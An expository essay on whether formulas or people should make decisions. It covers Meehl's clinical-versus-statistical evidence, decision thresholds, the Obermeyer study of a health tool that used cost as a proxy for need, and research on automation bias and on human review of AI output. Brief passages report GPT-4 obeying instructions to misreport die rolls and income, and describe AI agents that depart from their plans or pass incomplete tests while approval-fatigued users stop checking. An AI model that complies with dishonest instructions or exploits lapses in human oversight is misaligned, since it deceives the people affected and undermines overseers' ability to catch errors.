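The evidence begins in 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 people released on parole in Illinois. He took 21 facts about each person, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offences, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting success on parole but much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided. Grove and Meehl knew of no earlier comparison of the two methods when they wrote *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical,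 Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996).

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, reviewed about twenty comparisons of expert and statistical prediction in his 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He called a prediction clinical if a person reached it by thinking the evidence over. A statistical or mechanical prediction follows a fixed rule, so anyone who applies the rule to the same file gets the same answer. The rule did at least as well as the expert in every comparison but one, and a later correction turned that one into a tie. In a 1943 study, college counsellors predicted new students' grades from test scores, school grades, a personality questionnaire, an eight-page form and an interview. An equation that used only an aptitude score and school grades did as well as the counsellors for women and better for men.

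The book alarmed many clinicians and prompted many new comparisons. By 1996 Grove and Meehl could draw on 136 studies, on subjects from medical diagnosis to parole violations and bankruptcies. The formula predicted better in 64, the two methods were about equal in 64, and the expert predicted better in 8. They counted one method as better only if the gap was at least as large as the one between 50 and 60 per cent of predictions correct. The eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common that would identify a kind of case to leave to experts. Training and experience made little difference. The expert had more information than the formula in most of the studies, and never had less.

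When experts and a formula predict equally well, that is a reason to use the formula only if it is cheaper. It usually is. Meehl once estimated that deciding about a patient in a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least twelve times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. A more important limit is that each comparison needs an agreed outcome for scoring the predictions, such as whether a parolee broke the rules. The studies show which method predicts that outcome better, but they can't show how much weight a parole board should give that outcome.

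Meehl's argument is only about how to combine evidence, so people can still gather it. A nurse's impression that a patient is withdrawn can go into a formula. In the benefits office, reviewers could talk to families and rate their hardship from one to five, and a formula could weigh that rating against the size of the debt. The reviewers would give up only the last step, forming an overall impression of the whole file.

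Grove and Meehl argue that a dental school cannot follow both the formula and the admissions committee when they give different answers about an applicant, although most people's first reaction is to use both methods. The school therefore has to know which method is right more often. In *Doing AI*, Meyer (2024), an engineer at Tel Aviv University, reports a fairly consistent finding that a person with a decision aid does no better than the better of the two would do alone. If the formula is the better of the two, a person who can override it will on average make the decisions worse or leave them as they were. Researchers have since tested this prediction on judges.

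Susienka's claim that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability is an old objection to Meehl. Grove and Meehl answer it with the example of a prisoner forced to play Russian roulette, who must choose between a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers and another with five. He will play only once, yet nobody would say the choice doesn't matter. This is a good answer to the claim about probability, but not to Susienka's separate argument from dignity.

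They have less patience with experts who trust their own judgment without having kept a record of how often it was right. They write that "clinical experience is only a prestigious synonym for anecdotal evidence" when the person telling the anecdotes has a professional degree.

### Consistency and audit

Some of the formula's advantage comes from its consistency. Two households with identical files get identical results, whenever the office handles them. The psychologist Robyn Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, argued that even formulas with unoptimised weights can beat intuition. If a formula with rough weights outperforms an expert, the expert is probably losing accuracy by weighing the same facts differently from one case to the next. Still, the best results in the 136 studies came from formulas with weights fitted to data.

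A consistent procedure is also easier to audit. An auditor can change one fact, such as the district, in each of 10,000 old files, run the benefits office's tool on them overnight, and see which results change. The same test on a reviewer would take years, and she would soon notice what the auditor was doing. A consistent procedure is simpler to correct too, because one corrected rule applies to every later file, whereas a training day for forty reviewers changes how some of them work, and only temporarily. But a mistaken rule affects every file, as it did in Robodebt.

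### Choosing a threshold

When a formula estimates a 60 per cent chance that a household was overpaid, someone still has to decide how high the probability must be before the office acts. This threshold is often stored in a configuration file, where it looks like a decision for engineers.

Decision theory supplies a rule for choosing it. Let p be the probability that the problem is really there, for instance that a patient has a disease. Let C_FP be the cost of a needless action, known as a false positive, and C_FN the cost of a missed case, or false negative. Acting is a mistake only if the problem is absent, which has a probability of 1 − p, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C_FP. Doing nothing is a mistake only if the problem is present, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Acting is the better choice when

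(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

Adding p × C_FP to both sides and then dividing by C_FP + C_FN gives the threshold:

act when p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a missed case and a needless action are equally bad, the threshold for acting is a probability of 0.5. If a missed case is four times as bad, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.2. If 100 patients each have a 30 per cent chance of a disease, treating them all means about 70 needless treatments, and treating none means about 30 missed cases. When the two mistakes are equally bad, it is better to treat none, since 30 is less than 70. When a missed case is four times as bad, the 30 missed cases count as 120, and it is better to treat everyone. The better decision changes because someone has valued the mistakes differently, even though the prediction is the same.

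The right value depends on the setting. Martin (2019), in *Designing Ethical Algorithms*, observes that doctors generally prefer a false alarm to an undetected cancer, while criminal courts would rather free a guilty person than convict an innocent one. An employer may want to interview generously but hire cautiously, so its preference changes between stages of the same process. If a city council thought a wrong demand for money was four times as bad as a missed overpayment, its threshold for sending letters would be 0.8, and the household with a 60 per cent chance would not receive one.

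The threshold also depends on the action. A needless letter can frighten a family, but opening a file needlessly wastes only eight minutes of the office's time. The office could sensibly open a file when the probability reaches 0.1, but send a letter without review only when it reaches 0.95, or never.

Whenever officials fix the length of a list, they imply a number for a family's distress, though they may object that they can't give one. Suppose the last of the 300 households has a 25 per cent chance of having been overpaid, and the careless office sends it a letter anyway. The office is acting as though a missed overpayment were at least three times as bad as a wrong demand, because 0.25 is the threshold at which C_FN is three times C_FP. An engineer who leaves the software's threshold at 0.5 has treated the two mistakes as equally bad, perhaps without noticing. Supporters of dividing the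 work can fairly say that it is better to publish such a number than to leave it hidden.

The rule treats every wrong demand as equally harmful, although a demand for 40 euros from a comfortable household does less harm than one for 4,000 euros from a poor one. It also depends on accurate probabilities. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, notes that neural networks for medical images tend to be overconfident. If a network reports a probability of 0.3 when the true chance is 0.15, a hospital with a treatment threshold of 0.2 will treat patients whose actual risk is below that threshold.

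Even choosing how to measure a tool's success involves a judgment about which mistakes are worse. Gitau works on software that identifies plasma cells in bone marrow. Doctors count these cells to diagnose multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Suppose 5 per cent of the cells in a sample are plasma cells. A program that labels every cell as something else would be useless but still 95 per cent accurate, because plain accuracy gives a missed plasma cell the same weight as any other mistake.

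### A tool that predicted cost in place of need

Even with a sensible threshold, a tool may predict a poor proxy for what its users care about. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known study of this problem. American hospitals ran programmes that gave patients with complex illnesses extra nurses and appointments. Places were scarce, so hospitals bought software to rank patients by their future need for care. By industry estimates, such tools covered about 200 million people a year. The researchers obtained one tool's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, along with the data behind them and the patients' later health records.

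The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3 per cent of scores. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. The makers had deliberately left race out of the data. But the tool measured need by predicting how much each patient's care would cost, and Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including trouble getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and doctors' attitudes to Black patients. People who received less care cost less, so they got lower scores.

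The tool predicted cost almost equally well for both groups. At the median score, later care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. An auditor who checked only how well the tool predicted cost, as it was built to do, would have passed it.

To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the group that the hospital automatically put forward from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The simulation relied on the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which cannot be known in advance. A second experiment is a better guide to what a different target could achieve. The researchers trained three new predictors on the hospital's own data and looked at the top 3 per cent of patients under each.

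| What the tool predicted | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three predictors are technically sound, but each serves a slightly different purpose. The first identifies expensive patients, the second those whose emergencies better care might prevent, and the third those who are sick. Cost was a defensible choice, since the programme was partly meant to save money. But whoever chose it decided what the programme was for, and the choice nearly halved the Black share of the top group compared with a target based on illness.

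The doctors at the end of the process did little to restore the original purpose. They considered patients above the 55th percentile for enrolment, and 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled were Black. Drawing patients at random from the same score bands would have given 18.3 per cent, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two figures. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illnesses in each band would have given 26.9 per cent.

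Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then changed the model's target to an index that combined health with cost, keeping the same data and training process. This cut the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. They then began working on a better target for later versions. The figures come from scores more than a decade old, so they can't be used to judge what hospitals use now.

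### Whether ends and means come apart

The hospital example suggests amending this view so that the people who choose the goal also choose the proxy and the threshold. Even then, some of the remaining choices would depend on the goal, not only on technique.

The choice of inputs is one example. Engineers tend to give a model all the data they have, because they expect it to ignore whatever does not help. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that an extra input can make a model worse when the model predicts a proxy, such as arrests, instead of the real outcome, such as crime. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but only one lives in a heavily policed district. If where people live has little effect on how much crime they commit, the person in that district has probably committed fewer offences, because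 each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. For the same reason, that person is more likely to be arrested again. Adding the district to the model therefore improves its predictions of arrests but worsens its predictions of crime. In general, engineers should leave out an input if, among people who are alike on the other inputs, it is associated with more of the proxy but less of the real outcome, or the reverse.

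They then tested the idea on data that Obermeyer's group had released, in which synthetic values stood in for the confidential ones. One model predicted cost from all the available data, and a second did so without past spending or the patients' age, sex and race. The second model identified more patients who would have at least three chronic illnesses the following year, and more Black patients, regardless of how many places the programme had. But Meyer cites research on college admissions in which including race made the process both fairer and more efficient. People can't tell from the data alone whether to leave race out. They also need to know what the programme is trying to achieve and how the proxy departs from it.

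The examples a tool learns from can also contain unsettled questions of purpose or definition. Gitau points out that experienced specialists disagree about which borderline cells count as plasma cells, and that a majority vote hides this disagreement from anyone who later uses the data. Suppose the supplier trains the benefits office's tool on past cases in which the office recovered money. Families who paid without protest, including some who owed nothing, would count as successes. The tool would get better at finding people who don't argue, and its score on the supplier's test data would rise.

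Ends and means can therefore be separated only at some stages. Once people have settled the target, how serious each of the two mistakes is, the inputs and the examples, fitting the weights is technical work, and software does it much better than a committee. Before that point, a careful engineer has to keep going back to the council with questions. As Dewey would have expected, some of these questions will arise only after the tool has been in use for a while, which makes it hard to choose the goal just once.

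### Honesty when people set only the goal

Dividing the work also assumes that people will choose a goal as conscientiously as they would handle a case. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, published in *Nature*, give some reason to doubt it. In their first experiment, 597 people saw the results of ten die rolls in private and earned one cent for each point reported. An honest report would earn 35 cents on average, and a report of ten sixes would earn 60. One group reported its own rolls. The others had to leave the reporting to a machine, which they instructed in different ways:

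- Among people who reported the rolls themselves, about 95 per cent were honest.
- Among those who wrote a rule for the machine, stating what to report for each face of the die, about 75 per cent were honest.
- Others chose one of three sets of example reports to train the machine (honest, partly dishonest or all sixes), and about 50 per cent of them were honest.
- The last group set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". Only about 15 per cent of them were honest.

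In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty followed nearly the same pattern. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, the whole project included 13 studies and more than 8,000 participants.

Köbis and colleagues suggest that the pattern arises because people are uncomfortable seeing themselves as cheats. Someone who writes the rule has to state that a two should count as a six, while someone who turns the dial towards profit can let the machine work out how to earn more without ever stating a lie. The head of the benefits office who asks for maximum recoveries is in a similar position, because no one at that level has to write "collect from the families whose debts we could forgive".

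The percentages would not carry over to a real office, because the stakes were a few cents, no identifiable person lost anything, and a dial marked "profit" encourages people to turn it. Changing the labels to "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit" made no difference, but those labels also present profit as a legitimate goal. The ranking of the methods is more informative than the exact figures, and it is a problem for this view because the method that left the most to the machine produced the least honesty.

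Later experiments tested whether human and language-model agents would refuse instructions that people wrote in ordinary language. When the instructions asked for outright cheating on the die rolls, only 42 per cent of the human agents complied, even though refusing lost them a bonus, while GPT-4 complied 93 per cent of the time. In a version about declaring income for tax, the figures were 26 and 61 per cent. GPT-4 and the other models in the study are now old, and adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the user's instructions greatly reduced their compliance. But a plain formula never refuses, and an office that takes its staff off the cases to gain accuracy also loses the people most likely to object, as Colleen Taylor did to Robodebt.

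One remedy is to make the person who sets the goal look at what it will do. Before approving a revenue target, the head of the office could be required to read and sign twenty of the letters it would produce, including some to families with forgivable debts. This would make setting a goal more like writing a rule, and far more people were honest when they wrote rules. Köbis and colleagues similarly advise designers to avoid controls that let people claim not to know how a machine will interpret their instructions.

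### Faults that someone can find

Supporters of dividing the work have a good answer to much of this. The researchers could find the fault in the health tool because someone had specified in the software exactly what it should predict. They compared that quantity with illness and removed most of the bias by changing the target. If the hospital's doctors had chosen patients by impression, they might well have favoured the same people, perhaps because they saw those patients most often, and nobody could have corrected that by changing one variable. Similarly, a dial set to "maximize profit" leaves a record, while a manager's hint to a clerk may leave none. Köbis and colleagues allow that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people.

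But only people with access to the software can see the goal written into it. Most tools of this kind are proprietary, and Obermeyer and colleagues had unusual access. An auditor also needs a separate measure of what the tool is meant to achieve. The Society of Actuaries had already evaluated ten widely used health tools, including this one, but it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost, so its evaluation could not have revealed that using cost as the goal was the problem.

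Newer methods may make such checks easier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method called AEquity, which identified cost as a biased target using a sample of 1,024 patients, about 3 per cent of the available data. It compared cost with other outcomes in the same records, so it would be little help to an office that had recorded only the money it recovered.

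Finding a fault does not ensure that anyone corrects it, as Robodebt showed. The benefits office would need to publish its target and threshold and keep a few reviewers reading files. The council would need to vote on the target and threshold every year, after looking at a sample of the resulting decisions. The office could then keep most of the formula's accuracy, but it could no longer choose its goal only once.

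## Whether people notice when the tool is wrong

Reviewers who keep reading files protect households only if they notice the tool's mistakes. Researchers have spent more than thirty years testing whether people notice such mistakes, first with pilots and later with doctors, judges and officials. People often miss mistakes that they had the information to catch. The miss rate varies widely between workplaces and depends largely on what people can see besides the tool's output.

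### A monitoring aid that was right 94 per cent of the time

In *Automation*, a report for NASA from the late 1990s, the psychologist Linda Skitka describes five studies by her group at the University of Illinois at Chicago. In one of them, 80 students each flew eight simulated flights on a desktop computer. They steered with a joystick while watching a map and some gauges, and had to respond to 100 events by pressing the right button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half also had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended what to press. The aid stayed silent on six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others, so by either measure it was 94 per cent reliable. Skitka warned these students that the aid could be wrong and told them the map and gauges were always right.

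Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. Only one student followed none, and almost a quarter followed all six. Yet students with the aid gave more correct responses overall, on average.

| Type of event | Number of events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
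|---|---|---|---|
| The aid announced it correctly | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| The aid stayed silent | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| The aid gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

With the aid, students gave about 11 more correct responses on ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the twelve events where it failed. If every event matters equally, a manager should buy the aid. But if a mistake on one of those twelve events does more than about 1.8 times as much damage as a mistake on an ordinary event, the students were better off without it. In an aircraft or a hospital, the events that a tool gets wrong may well be the unusual and dangerous ones. Anyone who looked only at the total score would miss this, and would also miss that the aid itself led to the extra errors, since students without it handled nearly all twelve events correctly.

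The students followed the aid even though they underrated it, guessing on average that it was right about 82 per cent of the time. Those who agreed after the flights that the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" for the map and gauges followed more of its wrong instructions, with a correlation of 0.66. Some may have been explaining their behaviour in hindsight, but the correlation suggests that people who feel a tool has taken over responsibility for a task check the tool less, even after being told that it makes mistakes.

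### Failing to look, or looking and believing the machine

A student who follows a wrong instruction from the aid may not have looked at the gauge, or may have looked and believed the aid instead. Skitka separated these explanations by using written scenarios that gave students the evidence directly. In one, 70 students imagined being a pilot who hears a bang and smells smoke. The flight computer reports that engine 1 is on fire, but the gauges show that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing. The students chose 18 times which engine to shut down, and each time Skitka told them how often the computer and the gauges were right.

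The students mostly followed whichever source was more reliable, and split about evenly when the two were equally good. If people discounted what they see when a machine contradicts it, the students would have favoured the computer. Another 69 students given a scenario about a car, and 61 given one about a nuclear power station, also showed no general preference for the computer. Skitka concludes that people make commission errors mainly because they stop looking. Her evidence is good for this setting, but real tools seldom display their error rate beside another instrument's, and the students risked nothing by ignoring the computer.

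In the car and power station scenarios, students also tended to follow whichever source called for action, sometimes even when it was the less reliable one. In the power station, on a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer), the average was 0.36 when the computer called for a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges did. The monitoring aid in the flight simulation always prompted students to press something, so some of their errors may reflect a preference for acting over doing nothing. A tool that lists households for repayment demands also calls for action every time.

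Trained pilots did not do much better than the students. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) recount the 1992 simulator study on which Skitka modelled her engine scenario. An automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75 per cent did so. Only 25 per cent made the same mistake with a traditional checklist.

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which people do not consult evidence that contradicts the tool, from strong automation bias, in which they know about the evidence and follow the tool anyway. They regard the weak form as negligence. In the strong form, people treat the machine as an authority and give up their own judgement, which is harder to excuse as a moment's inattention. Jovchevski and colleagues would not call a failure to check bias if an unreasonable workload made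 checking impossible, as it does for the benefits office's reviewer with her 300 files.

In another of the NASA studies, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed the buttons, while the co-pilot helped watch the instruments and solved multiplication problems that stood in for a co-pilot's other work. The pairs did not miss significantly fewer events or follow significantly fewer wrong instructions than the students working alone. Across both groups, the averages were 1.85 of six events missed and 3.25 of six wrong instructions followed.

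One possible reason is social loafing, the tendency to try less hard when other people share a task. Skitka cites an earlier experiment in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors detecting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone. The co-pilots in her own study watched the same display as the pilot and also had a distracting job to do, so two people who decide separately, as the AI Act usually requires for a biometric match, might do better.

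### Radiologists, officials and judges

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspected breast cancer. An AI system appeared to suggest a grade for each, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80 per cent of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced graded about 20 per cent correctly, the moderately experienced 25 per cent and the most experienced 45 per cent.

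The radiologists had to look at the evidence to do the task, so Skitka's explanation does not fit them well. The suggested grade may have affected how they interpreted what they saw. Because the researchers made up the suggestions, later progress in AI has not made the result obsolete. However, three wrong suggestions in ten is a lot, and radiologists might respond differently to a system that is almost always right.

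Public officials may be less deferential. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, in which people read a prediction of how well teachers would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some were told the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Members of the public followed the algorithm no more often than the expert. They were more inclined to follow a poor rating when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, but the source of the rating again made no significant difference.

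Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants, shortly after a childcare benefits scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. The civil servants neither favoured the algorithm nor treated the minority teacher differently, perhaps because the scandal had made them more alert. But the experiments measured whether people trust an algorithm more than an expert, whereas Skitka measured whether people with an aid miss things they would otherwise catch. An official who accepts advice from both sources without checking it would show no bias in the Dutch experiments, though the person affected would be no better off. The result for members of the public suggests that people may check a tool selectively and accept its mistakes when they fit what they already believe.

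Judges often disagree with algorithms, but most do not improve the outcome when they override them. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial and can override an algorithm's recommendation. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so the researchers estimated it statistically. They found that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm on accuracy and fairness. These judges appeared to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to overreact less to striking events.

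A reviewer can be good at spotting a tool's errors and still make decisions less accurate. In an invented example, a tool that answers yes or no is right in 90 of 100 cases. A reviewer overrides 20 of its answers, including 8 of the 10 wrong ones. Overriding 20 at random would catch only about 2. But she also reverses 12 correct answers, so the number of correct decisions falls from 90 to 86. In yes-or-no decisions, overrides improve accuracy only if more than half of them are right, and this becomes harder as the tool improves because there are fewer mistakes to find.

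Overrides can also be unfair. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites research on bail in Kentucky, where judges overrode ratings of low or moderate risk more often for Black defendants than for white ones. This helped widen the racial gap in detention after the state introduced the tool.

### Child welfare staff who resisted wrong scores

De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a workplace where people did much better. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child welfare hotline decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. From August 2016, a tool used county records to estimate the risk to the children and gave most reports a score from 1 to 20. If the estimated risk that a child would be removed from home was in the highest band, staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

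A software fault then fed some wrong values, often zeros, into the calculation, so some of the scores on the screen were too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated the correct scores and compared them with staff's decisions up to December 2017. The data covered 11,802 reports, including those from before the tool arrived.

Staff decisions matched the correct scores, which staff had never seen, better than they matched the scores on the screen. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the others. Social workers who visited the families then opened a case for more than half of the underrated reports and 15 per cent of the others. Staff investigated 57 per cent of the reports that the tool wrongly placed in the highest band, compared with 66 per cent of all reports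 displayed in that band. But below the top of the scale, they did not clearly investigate reports with exaggerated scores less often than those with correct scores.

The staff do not seem to have known that the software was faulty. They caught many of its errors because they formed a view of each report from other information. They had heard the call and could open the original county records, which the fault had not corrupted. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think all of this probably helped, though they cannot tell from past records how much each factor contributed. Many of the errors were also small, and even the correct score is only an estimate of how much danger a child was in.

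De-Arteaga and colleagues also suggest that the type of task influences which mistake people make. Studies of automation bias mostly concern diagnosis, where someone could in principle find out the truth now, such as whether an engine is on fire. Studies of algorithm aversion, the opposite tendency, mostly concern forecasts of what people will do, where every method is sometimes wrong and people lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it fail. That would explain why radiologists followed too readily and judges overrode too readily. The hotline staff also used a forecast, yet they neither ignored it nor followed it blindly, so access to independent information may matter at least as much as the type of task.

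In the benefits office, a reviewer with time to read the payslips could likewise catch a misread bonus without learning that the software confuses bonuses with wages. The office should want her to report such cases as well as correct them, because otherwise the supplier will not know the rule needs changing.

### People and machines together

Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and the middle of 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved decisions, while tasks that involved creating something, such as a text, went better. The combination tended to beat both when people were better at the task than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This agrees with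 Grove and Meehl's warning about letting an expert override a good formula.

Most of these experiments used systems that are now obsolete, so their results for particular tasks are mainly of historical interest, but the overall pattern probably still matters. AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks, and if the pattern holds, those are the tasks where people changing the AI's output are most likely to reduce accuracy. But accuracy is only one reason to involve people, and the experiments did not measure whether anyone could answer for the decision afterwards.

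Later medical trials found similar results. According to a summary in *AI Consilium* (2026), access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning in one randomised trial, although GPT-4 did well alone. In another, it helped doctors make better decisions about patients' care, but they took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI gave its opinion either before or after the doctor. With either order, doctors did better than with conventional resources, but not clearly better than the AI alone.

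### Doctors and language models

Trials that plant errors in a language model's answers measure more directly whether doctors notice them. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. The researchers gave half of the doctors recommendations that contained deliberate errors for three of the six patients.

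Doctors who received unaltered advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the difference on those cases was about twice as large. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 per cent of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT. No group worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether doctors do better or worse with a sometimes faulty model than with none. The flawed advice lowered scores even though the doctors had taken a substantial course on AI.

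In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 doctors in dermatology, from 21 countries, to answer questions on their own, then showed them a language model's answer with its sources and let them revise. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. Over 736 decisions, the doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 correct answers with wrong ones. This is a net benefit if the mistakes are equally serious, but the 23 patients would have been better off if their doctors had not seen the model's answer.

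The sources made a large difference to whether doctors kept a correct answer. Doctors had answered correctly in 48 of the cases where the model was wrong. In 25 of these, they judged that none of the model's sources supported its answer, and they kept their own answer 23 times. In the other 23, they thought at least one source supported the model's answer, and they kept their own only 8 times. These numbers are small, and the supporting sources were not randomly assigned, so the model's mistakes may simply have been more convincing in those cases. But the doctors had reached their own answers before examining the evidence. Those who gave up a correct answer did so because the evidence the tool selected seemed to support the tool's answer, and telling them to check the sources would not have helped much if they had already done so.

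A trial with pathologists found far fewer such errors. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists examined lung samples with and without a specialised AI system, which was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. Accuracy fell after AI assistance in only 32 readings. Only 12 of these, equivalent to one in ten of the system's mistakes, met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. Access to the original evidence does not fully explain the difference, because the radiologists who were misled by wrong suggestions had it too. The design of the display or the nature of the errors may also matter.

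The language models in these trials are much less capable than those of late 2026, which make fewer mistakes. When a model makes fewer mistakes, the same inattention does less harm. But doctors also get less practice in catching errors and have more reason to stop trying, and the mistakes that remain may be harder to recognise. The trials cannot show which effect is larger, because an afternoon spent diagnosing six patients is too short for a doctor to become complacent.

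### More output than people can read

Most experiments give people enough time to check each answer, but many workplaces now do not. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the company's code, which a colleague normally reviews before merging it. Ten months later the company had nearly reached the goal, and AI was writing about 90 per cent of the pull requests.

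The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received at least one comment from a reviewer fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many without comment as before. On these figures, the number of changes that went in without human review grew about ninefold. Automated reviewers covered most of the difference, and examined 84 per cent of all pull requests.

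Yet the share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the week or two after one of their AI-written changes was merged. One explanation is that the automated reviewers were effective and much of the earlier human review had been a formality. He and colleagues interpret the result more cautiously, as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They note that reversals and quick fixes do not reveal every defect or outage, or show whether code will be hard to maintain.

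A developer can reverse a mistake only after somebody notices it. If the benefits office counted only the demands it later withdrew, its wrong letters would look just as harmless. The company's customers are other businesses, which, unlike many families in debt, will probably complain if something stops working. The company's figures are therefore better evidence of quality than a count of withdrawn demands would be, but they are less reliable for slow or hidden faults.

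AI agents add to the reviewer's work because they carry out many steps instead of giving a single answer. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe users who must repeatedly approve an agent's requests while pursuing their own task. Many develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying attention to what they approve. They also take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests. These shortcuts are sensible when time is short but fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests are incomplete.

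Some users may instead be learning where to direct their attention. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites measurements by Anthropic, an AI company, which suggest that experienced users let agents act without approval more often but also interrupt them more often. The interruptions are evidence that these users have not simply stopped watching. They do not show that the users watch well enough, because the measurements do not include how many problems the same users missed while the agent was running unattended.

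AI companies face the same difficulty in their own research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". It also analyses leading open-source AI projects and finds that output had increased while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line of code. Comments are an imperfect measure of review, since a reviewer can read carefully without commenting. But a company that can no longer read its code has to rely on other tools to find mistakes, and its staff then have to judge whether those tools are working.

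### Losing practice

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. As a machine takes over more of a job, its operators get less practice and know less about what is happening, but they must still take over when the machine fails, often in an unusual situation. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents and argue that using the agents erodes the abilities people need to oversee them.

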